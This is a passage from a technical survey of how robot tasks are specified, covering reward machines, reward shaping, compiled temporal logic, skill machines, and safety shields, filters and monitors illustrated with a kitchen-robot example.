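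A second method, hierarchical learning, trains a separate policy for each move between the reward machine's states and another policy to choose among them. It learns quickly but can be short-sighted. If the task is to fetch coffee and take it to an office, the coffee-fetching policy sends the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is closer to the office.

### Shaping from the machine's states

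Before the first success, the robot has nothing to guide it towards the tap, since rinsing pays 0. *Reward shaping* adds small intermediate rewards in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. It assigns a number $\Phi$, the potential, to each state, and replaces the reward $r$ for each transition with

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{new state}) - \Phi(\text{old state})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine alone. They pretend that the agent can make any proposition true at will, work out the best achievable reward $v(u)$ from each machine state, and set $\Phi = -v(u)$. Terminal states get 0.

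With $\gamma = 0.9$, Rinsed has a value of 1, and Start has a value of 0.9 because Start is one move further from the reward. A step that stays in Start now gives a reward of $-0.81 + 0.9 = 0.09$, and a step that stays in Rinsed gives $-0.9 + 1 = 0.1$. The robot therefore receives slightly more reward per step once it has rinsed the cup.

Shaping has the odd side effect of giving the robot a positive reward for failing, since shelving a dirty cup now gives a total of $-0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7$. The best policy is still the same because shaping adds 0.9 to the total for every course of action that begins in Start. For instance, the total for waiting forever rises from 0 to 0.9, which is still more than 0.7. But early in training, an agent may not have discovered the better options yet.

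### What the first experiments showed

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on simulated tasks with perfect labels and no world model. In two grid worlds, agents with counterfactual experience learned much faster than the baseline. The gap was largest in a Minecraft-like world with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were rarer. Hierarchical learning was often faster at first but settled on worse policies. Shaping helped the baseline and the agents with counterfactual experience in the grid worlds, but it made all the methods worse in a world of moving balls with continuous positions.

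The clearest result came from a simulated running robot with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points. In 1,000 steps, it completed an average of 9 laps with counterfactual experience and about 6 with hierarchical learning, which made it run at full speed to each point and overshoot. The baseline was no better than random after 30 million steps. In a second task, the robot only had to reach a distant point, with several markers on the way. Hierarchical learning did best, and counterfactual experience was unreliable because running to one marker taught the robot little about the others. Both methods need more computation per step than the baseline.

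These results date from before large vision-language models. The owner had to write the machine and the labelling function, then wait while the agent learned each new task. Researchers have since tried to remove all three requirements.

### Compiling other languages into reward machines

An owner who prefers formulas can write one and have a program convert it into a reward machine. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes reward machines as a common format for rewards specified in other languages. The program first converts the formula into an automaton, then adds rewards to its transitions, such as 1 for reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For the kitchen formula, the move from $q_1$ to $q_2$ would earn a reward of 1. Since the formula still forbids the puddle after that, a later move from $q_2$ to failure should earn a reward of $-1$ to cancel the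 first.

The method works for LTLf, for regular expressions (patterns like those in text searches), and for LTL formulas whose truth or falsity shows up after finitely many steps. One of Camacho and colleagues' examples is a bridge that requires wood and iron, in either order, and then a factory:

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}) \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})$$

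A common format lets researchers use one learning algorithm for all these languages, and it lets an owner combine requirements written in different ones. The conversion can be too slow for long formulas, although Camacho and colleagues note that existing tools work well in practice. A compiled machine contains only the rewards that someone attaches to whole formulas, so a person still has to decide how much worse a puddle is than a dirty cup.

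*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) starts from a description of what each high-level action requires and changes, as in classical AI planning. A program finds every plan that reaches the goal and fixes the order of steps only where the order matters. It then builds one reward machine that allows any of these plans. The best policy under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan.

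### Skill Machines

Even with a compiled machine, the agent normally must retrain for each new task. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training one skill for each proposition in advance and combining the skills when a task arrives.

Each skill estimates the value of every action for reaching every possible ending. "Or" takes the larger of two skills' values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts a skill's value from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values for that ending. Suppose the *rinsed* skill has a value of 0.7 for finishing with dry wheels and 0.9 for finishing with wet ones, because driving through the puddle is quicker. The *wet* skill has a value of 0 for the dry ending and 0.9 for the wet one, so "not wet" has values of 0.7 and 0. "Rinsed and not wet" then also has values of 0.7 and 0, so the robot goes around the puddle.

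For a new reward machine, a planner finds the most valuable transition in each machine state and any that lead to dead ends. It then combines the skills to pursue the valuable transition and avoid the dead ends. In Start, the robot would pursue "rinsed" while avoiding "shelf" and "wet". Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this always completes the task if actions have predictable effects and the agent can trigger every transition from anywhere. A kitchen doesn't meet the second condition, because a robot that has smashed the only cup can no longer rinse it. The behaviour is also optimal only for each stage, so it can be short-sighted in the same way as hierarchical learning.

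In an office grid world, the agent trained 11 skills for 100,000 steps and then attempted four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. The combined skills performed close to optimally with no further training, while ordinary Q-learning failed at this task after 400,000 steps. Some extra training on the task closed most of the remaining gap. In a second world, where the agent saw only images, its performance was again close to optimal on average, but small errors in the skills sometimes added up to failures on tasks with difficult prohibitions.

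### Machines written by foundation models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model, GPT-4o in most of the tests) to write a reward machine from a description of the task. One copy of the model writes the machine, a second criticises it, and the first revises it over several rounds. The model also writes a short Python function for each proposition and a plain-language instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's policy receives an embedding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it has learned when a similar instruction appears in another machine.

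In a task where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, GPT-4o's reward machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Dropping the key before opening the door subtracts 0.2, which cancels the reward for picking it up.

The tests covered several kinds of simulation:

- In three difficult grid-world tasks with keys and doors, the agent with a generated machine reached near-perfect scores. An ordinary learning agent, one with a bonus for curiosity and a language model acting directly made no progress.
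- In a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, it learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. Without the machine, the same learning algorithm barely got started.
- With a simulated robot arm, it succeeded more often than an agent with only a final reward on most tasks.
- After training on two tasks, one agent solved a third that combined familiar subgoals, without further training.

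The comparison agents mostly had no intermediate rewards, so these results show that a foundation model can break a task into useful stages, but not that a reward machine is better than a detailed reward function written by an expert. Creus Castanver and colleagues also report where people had to help. One machine had no transition for a dropped key, and another had too few intermediate rewards. In the robot arm task, the agent grasped the object but didn't move it until a person rescaled the initial reward values.

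Reward machines are short enough for anyone to check, and checking the published ones reveals mistakes. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that a machine preserves the best policy if no loop through its states earns a net reward and the final reward outweighs the rest. They say all their machines meet the first condition, but the robot-arm machine in their appendix doesn't. The robot gains 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, which resets the machine, so it can earn 0.2 each time it repeats the cycle. The diamond machine lists its rewards for stone, iron and the diamond under transitions that it doesn't contain. Errors like these could be much harder to find in a neural network that scored images.

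The labelling functions are harder to transfer to a kitchen. The prompt lists the simulator's internal variables, and the generated code reads them. For example, the agent has the key if the variable for what it is carrying contains a key, and it has entered the goal room if it is in the leftmost five columns of the map. A real kitchen has no variable for whether the cup is rinsed. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, write conditions directly on the agent's observations instead of using a separate labelling function, and their method matches the results of ordinary reward machines. This is practical when the observations are meaningful quantities such as positions, but nobody can write a formula over pixels for "rinsed". Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a vision-language model to label images, and an earlier system, Ground-Compose-Reinforce,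 learns the labels from examples (see "Whether formal propositions survive learned perception").

### Scoring imagined futures

The agents in these experiments learned by acting in a simulator, but a planner with a world model could use the same machine. For each candidate plan, it would take four steps:

1. The world model predicts the latent states $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H$.
2. A labelling network reads the true propositions $\sigma_h$ from each predicted state.
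3. A copy of the machine starts in the real machine's current state and runs on these labels, which gives the machine states $u_1, \dots, u_H$.
4. The planner adds up the rewards and the value of the machine state in which the plan ends.

The planning cost would then be

$$J = -\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1}\, \delta_r(u_{h-1}, \sigma_h) + \gamma^{H} v(u_H)\right)$$

where $u_0$ is now the machine's current state, $v$ is the value used for shaping, and the sum stops if the machine reaches a terminal state. After the robot acts, the real machine advances on labels from real images. It therefore keeps track of the chore even though each plan covers only a small part of it.

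Suppose the machine is in Start and no plan is long enough to reach the shelf. If we ignore discounting within the plan, a plan that finishes rinsing scores −1, one that achieves nothing scores −0.9, and one that crosses the puddle scores 1. The planner picks the lowest score, so it chooses to rinse. But if no plan gets as far as rinsing, plans that approach the tap score the same as plans that stand still, and the cross-entropy method has no better plans to build on. The planner would need a finer score within each stage, such as the distance to an image of the cup under the tap.

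As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a reward machine on a learned world model's predictions, though researchers have tested most of the parts. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a small classifier checks each imagined latent state and gives a reward of 1 if the robot's task looks complete, so it is in effect a labelling function with one proposition. The researchers didn't train a reward model for a second world model because its predictions weren't accurate enough. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) describes a navigation agent with an explicit memory that updates along each imagined path and affects the predicted reward. A reward machine's state would play the same role, but this memory doesn't follow an automaton's rules.

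The closest test uses legal rules. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to read a cube's position from the latent states that DINO-WM predicts. A simulated arm had to push the cube across a grid without entering a forbidden cell, and the planner discarded any action predicted to break this rule. The cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as without the rules. Allowing a margin for errors in the predicted position raised this to 88.7%. So labels from predicted states can steer a planner, but they were wrong often enough to matter even with one cube on a nine-cell grid. Such errors could matter more in a reward machine, since a single false "rinsed" label would change every later reward in the imagined plan.

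For future work, Zoellner and colleagues suggest combining the two differently, with a model that predicts the next automaton state without predicting the environment in between. Each prediction could then cover a whole stage of a chore, such as rinsing the cup, instead of a fraction of a second.

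## The case for layering formal safety constraints over a learned goal

An owner who uses only one of the four formats has to express the whole task in it. The fifth proposal splits the task between two formats. A picture or a sentence specifies what the robot should achieve, and a formal constraint specifies what it must never do. For the kitchen chore, the owner could supply a photograph of the cup on the shelf and the formula G ¬wet, which forbids the wet floor.

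Supporters argue that goals and prohibitions suit different formats. Goals change with every chore and are often hard to define exactly, whereas a robot needs only a few prohibitions, and most of them apply to every chore. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designer can specify in temporal logic that the car must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit. The car can then learn to handle subtler matters, such as a passenger's wish for a quick but smooth ride.

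Prohibitions are also easy to check. A *safety specification* is a rule whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. Once the robot has touched the puddle, it has broken G ¬wet, whatever it does next. Failure to reach a goal is harder to check, because no finite trace can show that the robot will never put the cup on the shelf.

The prohibitions a robot must follow may not stay fixed. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around one patient's bed, and a homeowner who doesn't want the vacuum cleaner to go under a standing desk. Nobody could list such rules in advance, so several recent systems let people add constraints while the robot is in use.

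### Prohibitions and penalties

A planner could instead penalize each violation, but then a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. Waldner and colleagues compared the two approaches using a simulated arm that pushed a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre cell. One planner discarded any push it predicted would break the rule. The other added 0.067 m, half the width of a cell, to the cube's final distance from the goal for each such push.

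Suppose a plan through the centre has one violation and ends 0.05 m from the goal, while the best plan around the centre ends 0.15 m away. With the penalty, the costs are 0.117 and 0.15, so the planner crosses the forbidden cell. A penalty of 0.2 m changes the costs to 0.25 and 0.15, which keeps the cube out. But if the best plan around the centre ended 0.30 m away, the planner would cross the cell even with the larger penalty.

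A penalty larger than any possible gain works like a prohibition. No two points on this grid are more than about 0.57 m apart, so a penalty of 0.6 m would be enough. With a goal image, however, the objective is a distance between embeddings, and nobody knows how much that distance can shrink.

The table shows what happened in 400 runs per planner, counting only the ban on the centre cell.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Kept the cube out of the centre |
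|---|---|---|
| No rule | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Penalty of 0.067 m | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Hard constraint | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The robot still violated the hard constraint in a third of the runs because the planner applied it to predicted positions, which were sometimes wrong. The success rate with this constraint was low because another rule froze the robot after a violation.

### Filtering the robot's actions

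A safety filter, or shield, sits between the agent and the robot's motors. The agent pursues its goal as usual, and the filter intervenes only when an action would be unsafe. The same filter can therefore work with a goal-image planner, a vision-language-action model (VLA) or a person with a joystick.

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from a safety specification and an *abstraction*, a simplified model that lists everything the environment might do. A program treats the two as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to respond. It finds the *winning region* $W$, the set of game states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, however the environment behaves. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows the actions

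$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state.

The main example is a 100-litre water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve at 93 litres could therefore raise the level to 99, which is allowed, but opening it at 94 could raise it to 100. The shield prevents this by keeping the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

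A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, so it also works with an agent that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the rule and block an action only if, under the abstraction, it could lead to a violation. But someone has to write the abstraction, which is feasible for a water tank and much harder for a bag of sweets.

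Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the abstraction with a learned world model. They first train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled images, so that it is negative for latent states that show a failure, such as spilled sweets, and positive for others. A second network then learns the value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

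where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the worst score that the robot will encounter if it does everything it can to stay safe. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

Suppose $\ell$ is the robot's distance from the puddle in metres, and the robot is 0.4 m away. If braking would stop it 0.1 m short, the value is min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.1. If it is going so fast that it would end up 0.1 m into the puddle even with braking, the value is −0.1, although it has not reached the puddle yet.

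Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a separate policy, trained only to keep the value high, takes over.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A policy trained with a penalty for knocking them over still did so in 36% of 50 trials. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter, which estimated the probability of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. At the stricter of two settings, violations fell to 22%, but the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

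The team tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. It stopped a human operator from yanking the bag up by its closed end but allowed a lift from the open end. With a policy that had learned a bad grip, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. Some sweets still fell out in about a quarter of the runs, though usually less than 5% of the bag.

This filter enforces a single rule, and a new rule requires new labels and more training. Feng and colleagues let people state the rule in words. A language model converts each instruction into a short template listing the constraint type, the object, a minimum distance and speed limits. Image-recognition software locates the object, and their filter simulates many possible movements to check whether the robot can stay within the limits. For example, "Be quiet around the bed" becomes "keep away from the bed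 or move slowly near it." If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the language model is supposed to prompt the user to clarify.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single filter that receives the constraint as text along with the camera images. The filter uses no templates, so an owner has no intermediate step to read and correct, as they do with Feng and colleagues' method. It reduced violations in pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, but generalized only partly to constraints that were not in its training data. Tabbara and colleagues also note that adding the rule to a VLA's instruction may not be enough, because a constraint stated there can have little effect on the robot's actions.

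### Constraints inside the planner

A filter can leave a planner stuck. If the shortest route to the shelf crosses the puddle, a planner that doesn't know the constraint may propose that route again each time the filter intervenes. If the planner's search includes the constraint, it can look for a route around the puddle from the start.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a planner, SLS², built on a modified LeWorldModel. The goal is still an image, and the planner still minimises the distance to its embedding. A classifier $c$ scores each predicted state, giving high scores to states that obey the constraint. Both the predictions and the classifier can be wrong, so the planner uses safety margins set by *conformal calibration*.

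Conformal calibration turns a sample of past errors into a limit for future ones. Suppose the team has measured 99 prediction errors on data that it did not use for training. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. In general, for $n$ measured errors and an acceptable failure rate $\delta$, the limit is the $k$-th smallest error, with

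$$k = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$$

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Each added step gives a plan another chance to fail, so SLS² divides the total allowed failure rate among the steps. If a ten-step plan is allowed a total failure rate of 10%, each step gets 1%, which requires at least 99 measured errors. With fewer, the error limit is infinite and no plan qualifies.

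SLS² then works as follows:

1. A network estimates in which directions the world model's error is likely to be large for a given state and action. Calibration sets the overall size of this error region.
2. The planner searches for a path together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it. It calculates how far errors could still push the robot from the path at each step, which gives a "tube" around the path.
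3. The planner accepts a path only if each predicted state $\zeta_k$ satisfies

$$c(\zeta_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$$

The threshold $\eta$ comes from calibrating the classifier on images that violate the constraint. The margin $\tau_k$ reflects the width of the tube at step $k$. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 and the margins for three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A path with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45 fails at the third step, where it needs 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, even though every score is above 0.2. The planner also keeps the tube within the range of latent states in the calibration data.

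Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation, with 35 combinations of start and goal per task. In one task, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

| Method | Cube: safe | Cube: safe and reached the goal | Rope: safe | Rope: safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Constraint without the tube margins | 31% | 28% | 69% | 61% |
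| Latent safety filter | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |

The second row shows how much the margins matter, because that planner differs from SLS² only in lacking them. The filter results are weaker evidence. Nath and colleagues trained the filter for these tasks themselves, and on the rope it did worse than no constraint because its value network could not tell safe states from unsafe ones. In a third task, which limited an arm's joint angle, the filter and SLS² both succeeded every time.

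### Constraints as an input to the policy

VLAs have no planning objective or search to constrain, so *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to take a signal temporal logic (STL) formula as an extra input, alongside the camera images and the instruction. An encoder processes the formula as a graph of its operators and limits. Before policy training, the encoder learns to help predict the formula's robustness on recorded flights, so that its output reflects what the formula means.

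The policy then learns in two stages. It first imitates flights that satisfy their formulas. Next, it compares pairs of flights with the same instruction and formula, and learns to prefer the flight that satisfies the formula over the one that violates it. An extra loss term discourages it from getting worse at imitating the preferred flights.

The tests used a simulated drone in ten warehouses. The instruction was to visit certain regions in order, and the formula restricted the drone's position over time. Some formulas used "eventually" as well as "always", so they included requirements as well as prohibitions.

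| Formulas | Policy without formula: satisfied it | Logic-VLA: satisfied it | Policy without formula: did the task | Logic-VLA: did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

Logic-VLA raised satisfaction by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, while task success fell by at most 1.8 points. A version trained to maximise robustness directly again shows the problem with penalties. On familiar formulas, it satisfied 76.2% of them and completed 68.5% of the tasks. Doubling the weight on robustness raised satisfaction only to 78.8% and cut task success to 45.0%.

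Wang and colleagues also tried adding the formula to the instruction as text, with the same two-stage training. Satisfaction was 66.5% on familiar formulas and 70.1% on formulas with new numbers, so the encoder helps. But nothing guarantees that the policy will satisfy the formula, and even with the encoder it violated the formula in 18% to 25% of flights. That may be acceptable for a route preference but not for a rule that protects people, which would still need a filter.

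### Monitoring the robot while it works

A runtime monitor checks a formula as the robot moves and raises an alarm when the robot breaks it. Ordinary temporal logic needs a detector for each proposition, such as *wet*. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detectors with reference images, so the owner could define *wet* with a few photographs of the robot in the puddle.

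In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), a predicate consists of a set of target embeddings $Z_{\text{target}}$, a distance function $d$, a threshold $\epsilon$, a comparison such as ≤, and a rule for combining distances, usually the minimum. With these usual choices, the predicate is true of the current embedding $z$ if

$$\min_{z_g \in Z_{\text{target}}} d(z, z_g) \le \epsilon$$

Predicates combine through "not", "and", "until", "eventually" and "always", as in other temporal logics. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, a formula requires a gripper to remain empty. In four successive frames, the distances to the nearest image of an empty gripper are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the monitor raises an alarm at that frame, when the gripper has closed around an object.

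The threshold is the largest distance at which the monitor counts the predicate as true. It can be either the value that best balances missed and false detections on labelled recordings, or one set by conformal calibration. In conformal calibration, the program finds each recording's largest distance among the frames in which the predicate is actually true, then uses the $k$-th smallest of these distances as the threshold, with $k$ as before. With $\delta = 0.1$, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance, in a new recording from the same source, of recognising every frame in which the predicate is true.

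This guarantee suits prohibitions, since the monitor should never miss a wet floor. It suits goals less well because it doesn't limit false detections. With a generous threshold for "the cup is on the shelf", the monitor could report success while the cup is still in the gripper.

In a simulated driving task, Kapoor and colleagues found that the monitor agreed with the true state in 96.5% to 98.6% of frames, but this was easy to achieve because the car was rarely in the places that mattered. The calibrated monitor detected 92% of the frames in which the car was inside the zone it had to avoid, and 30% of its detections were false. It identified the order of two events correctly in every run.

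On real robot-arm recordings, the monitor agreed with human-defined phases of the task in 94% of frames, compared with 57% for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. It got the order of phases right in four of five recordings. The test used few recordings and compared the monitor with a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show that reference images work better than current vision-language models. The monitor failed where the encoder represented two phases similarly. Waldner and colleagues object that ETL moves the problem of connecting symbols to perception without solving it. They argue that named propositions let an auditor trace each verdict back to the facts behind it.

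### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The robot never breaks the rule | The abstraction covers everything the environment can do, the labels are correct, and the robot starts in the winning region |
| Latent safety filter | In theory, the best effort to avoid failure as the world model represents it | The model, the classifier and the value network are accurate |
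| Feng and colleagues' filter | Nothing formal, because it looks only a short time ahead and samples its options | In practice, the robot can stop quickly and the software locates objects correctly |
| SLS² | The robot stays within the tube with a chosen probability | New errors resemble the calibration errors, and the controller can handle them |
| Logic-VLA | Nothing | Does not apply |
| ETL with conformal calibration | The monitor recognises every true frame of a run with a chosen probability | New runs resemble the calibration runs |

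A shield's proof fails if its model is wrong. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102, and the shield would allow it. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of a car that never turned right, so the safety filter treated states as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car. This made the filter too cautious, but a model trained without examples of skidding could cause a filter to allow unsafe actions.

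Incorrect labels can also cause an agent to violate a correct rule. When Waldner and colleagues gave their planner the cube's true position instead of its predicted one, compliance with the full set of rules rose from 64.7% to 93% (see "Whether formal propositions survive learned perception").

Calibration requires that new data come from the same source as the old. Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from runs with random starts and goals to make this more plausible. But a planner searches for futures that score well, and these may include states where the model's errors make the outcome look better than it is. A new lamp in the kitchen could also change every image. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee allows some failures. If it allows a 10% failure rate per chore, a robot that does 20 chores a day could fail twice a day on average and still meet it.

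Finally, a filter can only choose a safe action if there is one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield can always find one from any state in the winning region. Feng and colleagues' filter may find no safe movement, though they note that a ground robot can usually brake within a few steps. Stopping is less helpful for a drone in flight or an arm halfway through pouring boiling water.

### Exceptions and duties after a violation

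The rule "always not wet" has no exceptions, and once the robot has broken it, no later action can satisfy it. Laws usually allow exceptions and specify what to do after a violation. Waldner and colleagues therefore write their rules in *defeasible deontic logic*, a formal language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. The centre cell is normally forbidden, but a green sign overrides that rule and permits entry. If the cube is in the cell illegally, another rule requires the robot to move it to the nearest legal cell.

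The planner responded to the exception. The robot moved the cube into the centre on 53.5% of its opportunities when entry was permitted and 7.4% when it was forbidden. The researchers also changed the rules during each of 400 runs. The cube was in the centre cell at that moment in 152 runs, and in 112 of these the new rules no longer allowed it there. In 114 of the 152 runs, the robot had moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step. The legal reasoning took under 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds for planning each action.

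The duty to leave the cell came into force 129 times for the planner with hard constraints, but in 68 of these cases the planner had misjudged the cube's position and the cube wasn't in the cell. How often the robot obeyed the ban also depends on what "in the cell" means. It obeyed in 94.8% of runs if the phrase refers to the cube's centre, but in 65.5% of the same runs if it refers to any part of the cube.

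### When the task and the constraint conflict

If the puddle spreads until it blocks every route to the shelf, a hard constraint stops the robot from finishing the chore, while a penalty lets it drive through the water if the reward for the cup is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Neither response is always right, since the owner may accept wet wheels but not want the robot to cross broken glass.

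Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the formula never conflicts with the instruction. Their training data fit this assumption, since every formula was paired with a recorded flight that satisfied both the formula and the instruction. The results therefore don't show what Logic-VLA would do if the two conflicted. It might violate the formula or fail to carry out the instruction, without reporting the conflict.

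Waldner and colleagues include a rule for conflicts between their laws. When a red sign obliges the robot to enter the centre cell, which another law forbids, the robot must stop moving. The planner with hard constraints obeyed this rule in all 1,311 conflicts it faced, and the planner with penalties obeyed it in 38% of its conflicts. Stopping is a sensible default for a cube on a table, and it gives a person time to decide what to do.

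A constraint can also block a task that is possible. Suppose the owner adds the rule that the cup must not touch the shelf until the robot has rinsed it. The goal photograph still shows only a cup on a shelf, so the planner moves the cup towards the shelf until the rule stops it. Nothing in the planner's objective favours a trip to the tap, so unless it plans far enough ahead to find one by chance, the robot will wait in front of the shelf with a dirty cup. The owner has to include the rinsing in the goal as well, with a picture of the cup under the tap or a sentence that mentions rinsing.

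## Which tasks each format can express

The robot at the shelf is stuck because a photograph of the finished chore cannot express the trip to the tap. Every format has some tasks it cannot express. Researchers have proved some of these limits for temporal logic and reward machines, but their results seem to conflict because "more expressive" has two meanings.

### Successful traces and ranked policies

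A task statement can divide traces into successes and failures. In this sense, one format is more expressive than another if it can describe every set of successful traces that the other can, and at least one more.

A task statement can also rank policies from best to worst. An owner might prefer a robot that shelves a clean cup to one that leaves the cup in the sink, and prefer either to one that drives through the puddle. In this second sense, a format is more expressive if it can specify more rankings.

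Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a task statement must rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best one, because training will probably end with an imperfect policy. If only the best policy mattered, a Markov reward could express any task whose best policy always takes the same action in a given state. The same argument applies to planners, because the cross-entropy method spends its early rounds comparing bad plans.

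Shao calls reward machines less expressive than linear temporal logic (LTL) because they cannot express requirements on infinite sequences. One such requirement is that a robot keep returning to the kitchen forever, written G F kitchen in LTL. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 per visit, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. A robot that visits at each of its first ten steps and never again gets a total of 6.5, while one that visits every ten steps forever, starting at the first, gets 1.5, even though only the second does the task. Other rewards can't fix this, because after enough steps, later rewards barely change the discounted total, but no finite number of steps determines whether the visits will continue.

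But Shao also notes that reward machines match regular expressions. Regular expressions are strictly more expressive than LTL on finite traces, according to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020). So reward machines can express some finite tasks that LTL can't, though they are weaker than LTL for endless tasks such as patrolling. People might still prefer formulas because, as the same paper explains, regular expressions have no direct way to write "not" or "and".

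### A comparison of 17 formalisms

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use rankings instead. They compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, long-run average rewards and several ways of combining multiple rewards. Their definition is that formalism $X$ covers formalism $Y$ if

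$$\mathrm{Ord}_X(E) \supseteq \mathrm{Ord}_Y(E) \quad \text{for every environment } E$$

where $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ is the set of policy rankings that $X$ can produce in $E$. An environment has finitely many states and actions. A reward machine ranks policies by their expected discounted reward, and an LTL formula ranks them by their probability of satisfying it.

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they prove either that $X$ covers $Y$ or that it doesn't. Reward machines cover Markov rewards, but reward machines and LTL don't cover each other. This doesn't contradict Shao's point about infinite sequences, which concerns sets of traces.

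The study ranks only stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues chose this restriction because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce stationary policies.

The negative results also hold for policies with memory. If a format can't produce some ranking of the stationary policies, it can't produce any ranking of a larger set that contains that ranking. Some of the positive results fail for policies with memory. For stationary policies, a formalism that considers only how often each transition occurs can express any task a reward machine can. But two policies with memory can have the same transition frequencies and earn different rewards from a reward machine.

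### Why LTL cannot rank three certain outcomes

The proof uses an environment with one state and three actions, all of which lead back to that state. Policy A always takes the first action, policy B the second and policy C the third. Nothing is random, so each policy produces exactly one trace, and a formula is either true of that trace (value 1) or false (value 0).

No formula can rank A above B and B above C. To rank A above B, it would have to be true of A's trace and false of B's, but to rank B above C, it would have to be true of B's. A Markov reward of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions does give this ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policies' returns are 10, 0 and −10.

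The limit applies only when the outcomes are certain. If three policies satisfy a formula with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the formula still ranks them. The limit also doesn't apply to the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula, because robustness is a number with many possible values.

### Why reward machines cannot reproduce a sudden jump

An example for the opposite direction is a robot beside a staircase. At each step, it either stays where it is or rolls over the edge and remains at the bottom forever. Under policy $\pi_\alpha$, the robot rolls over the edge with probability $\alpha$ at each step.

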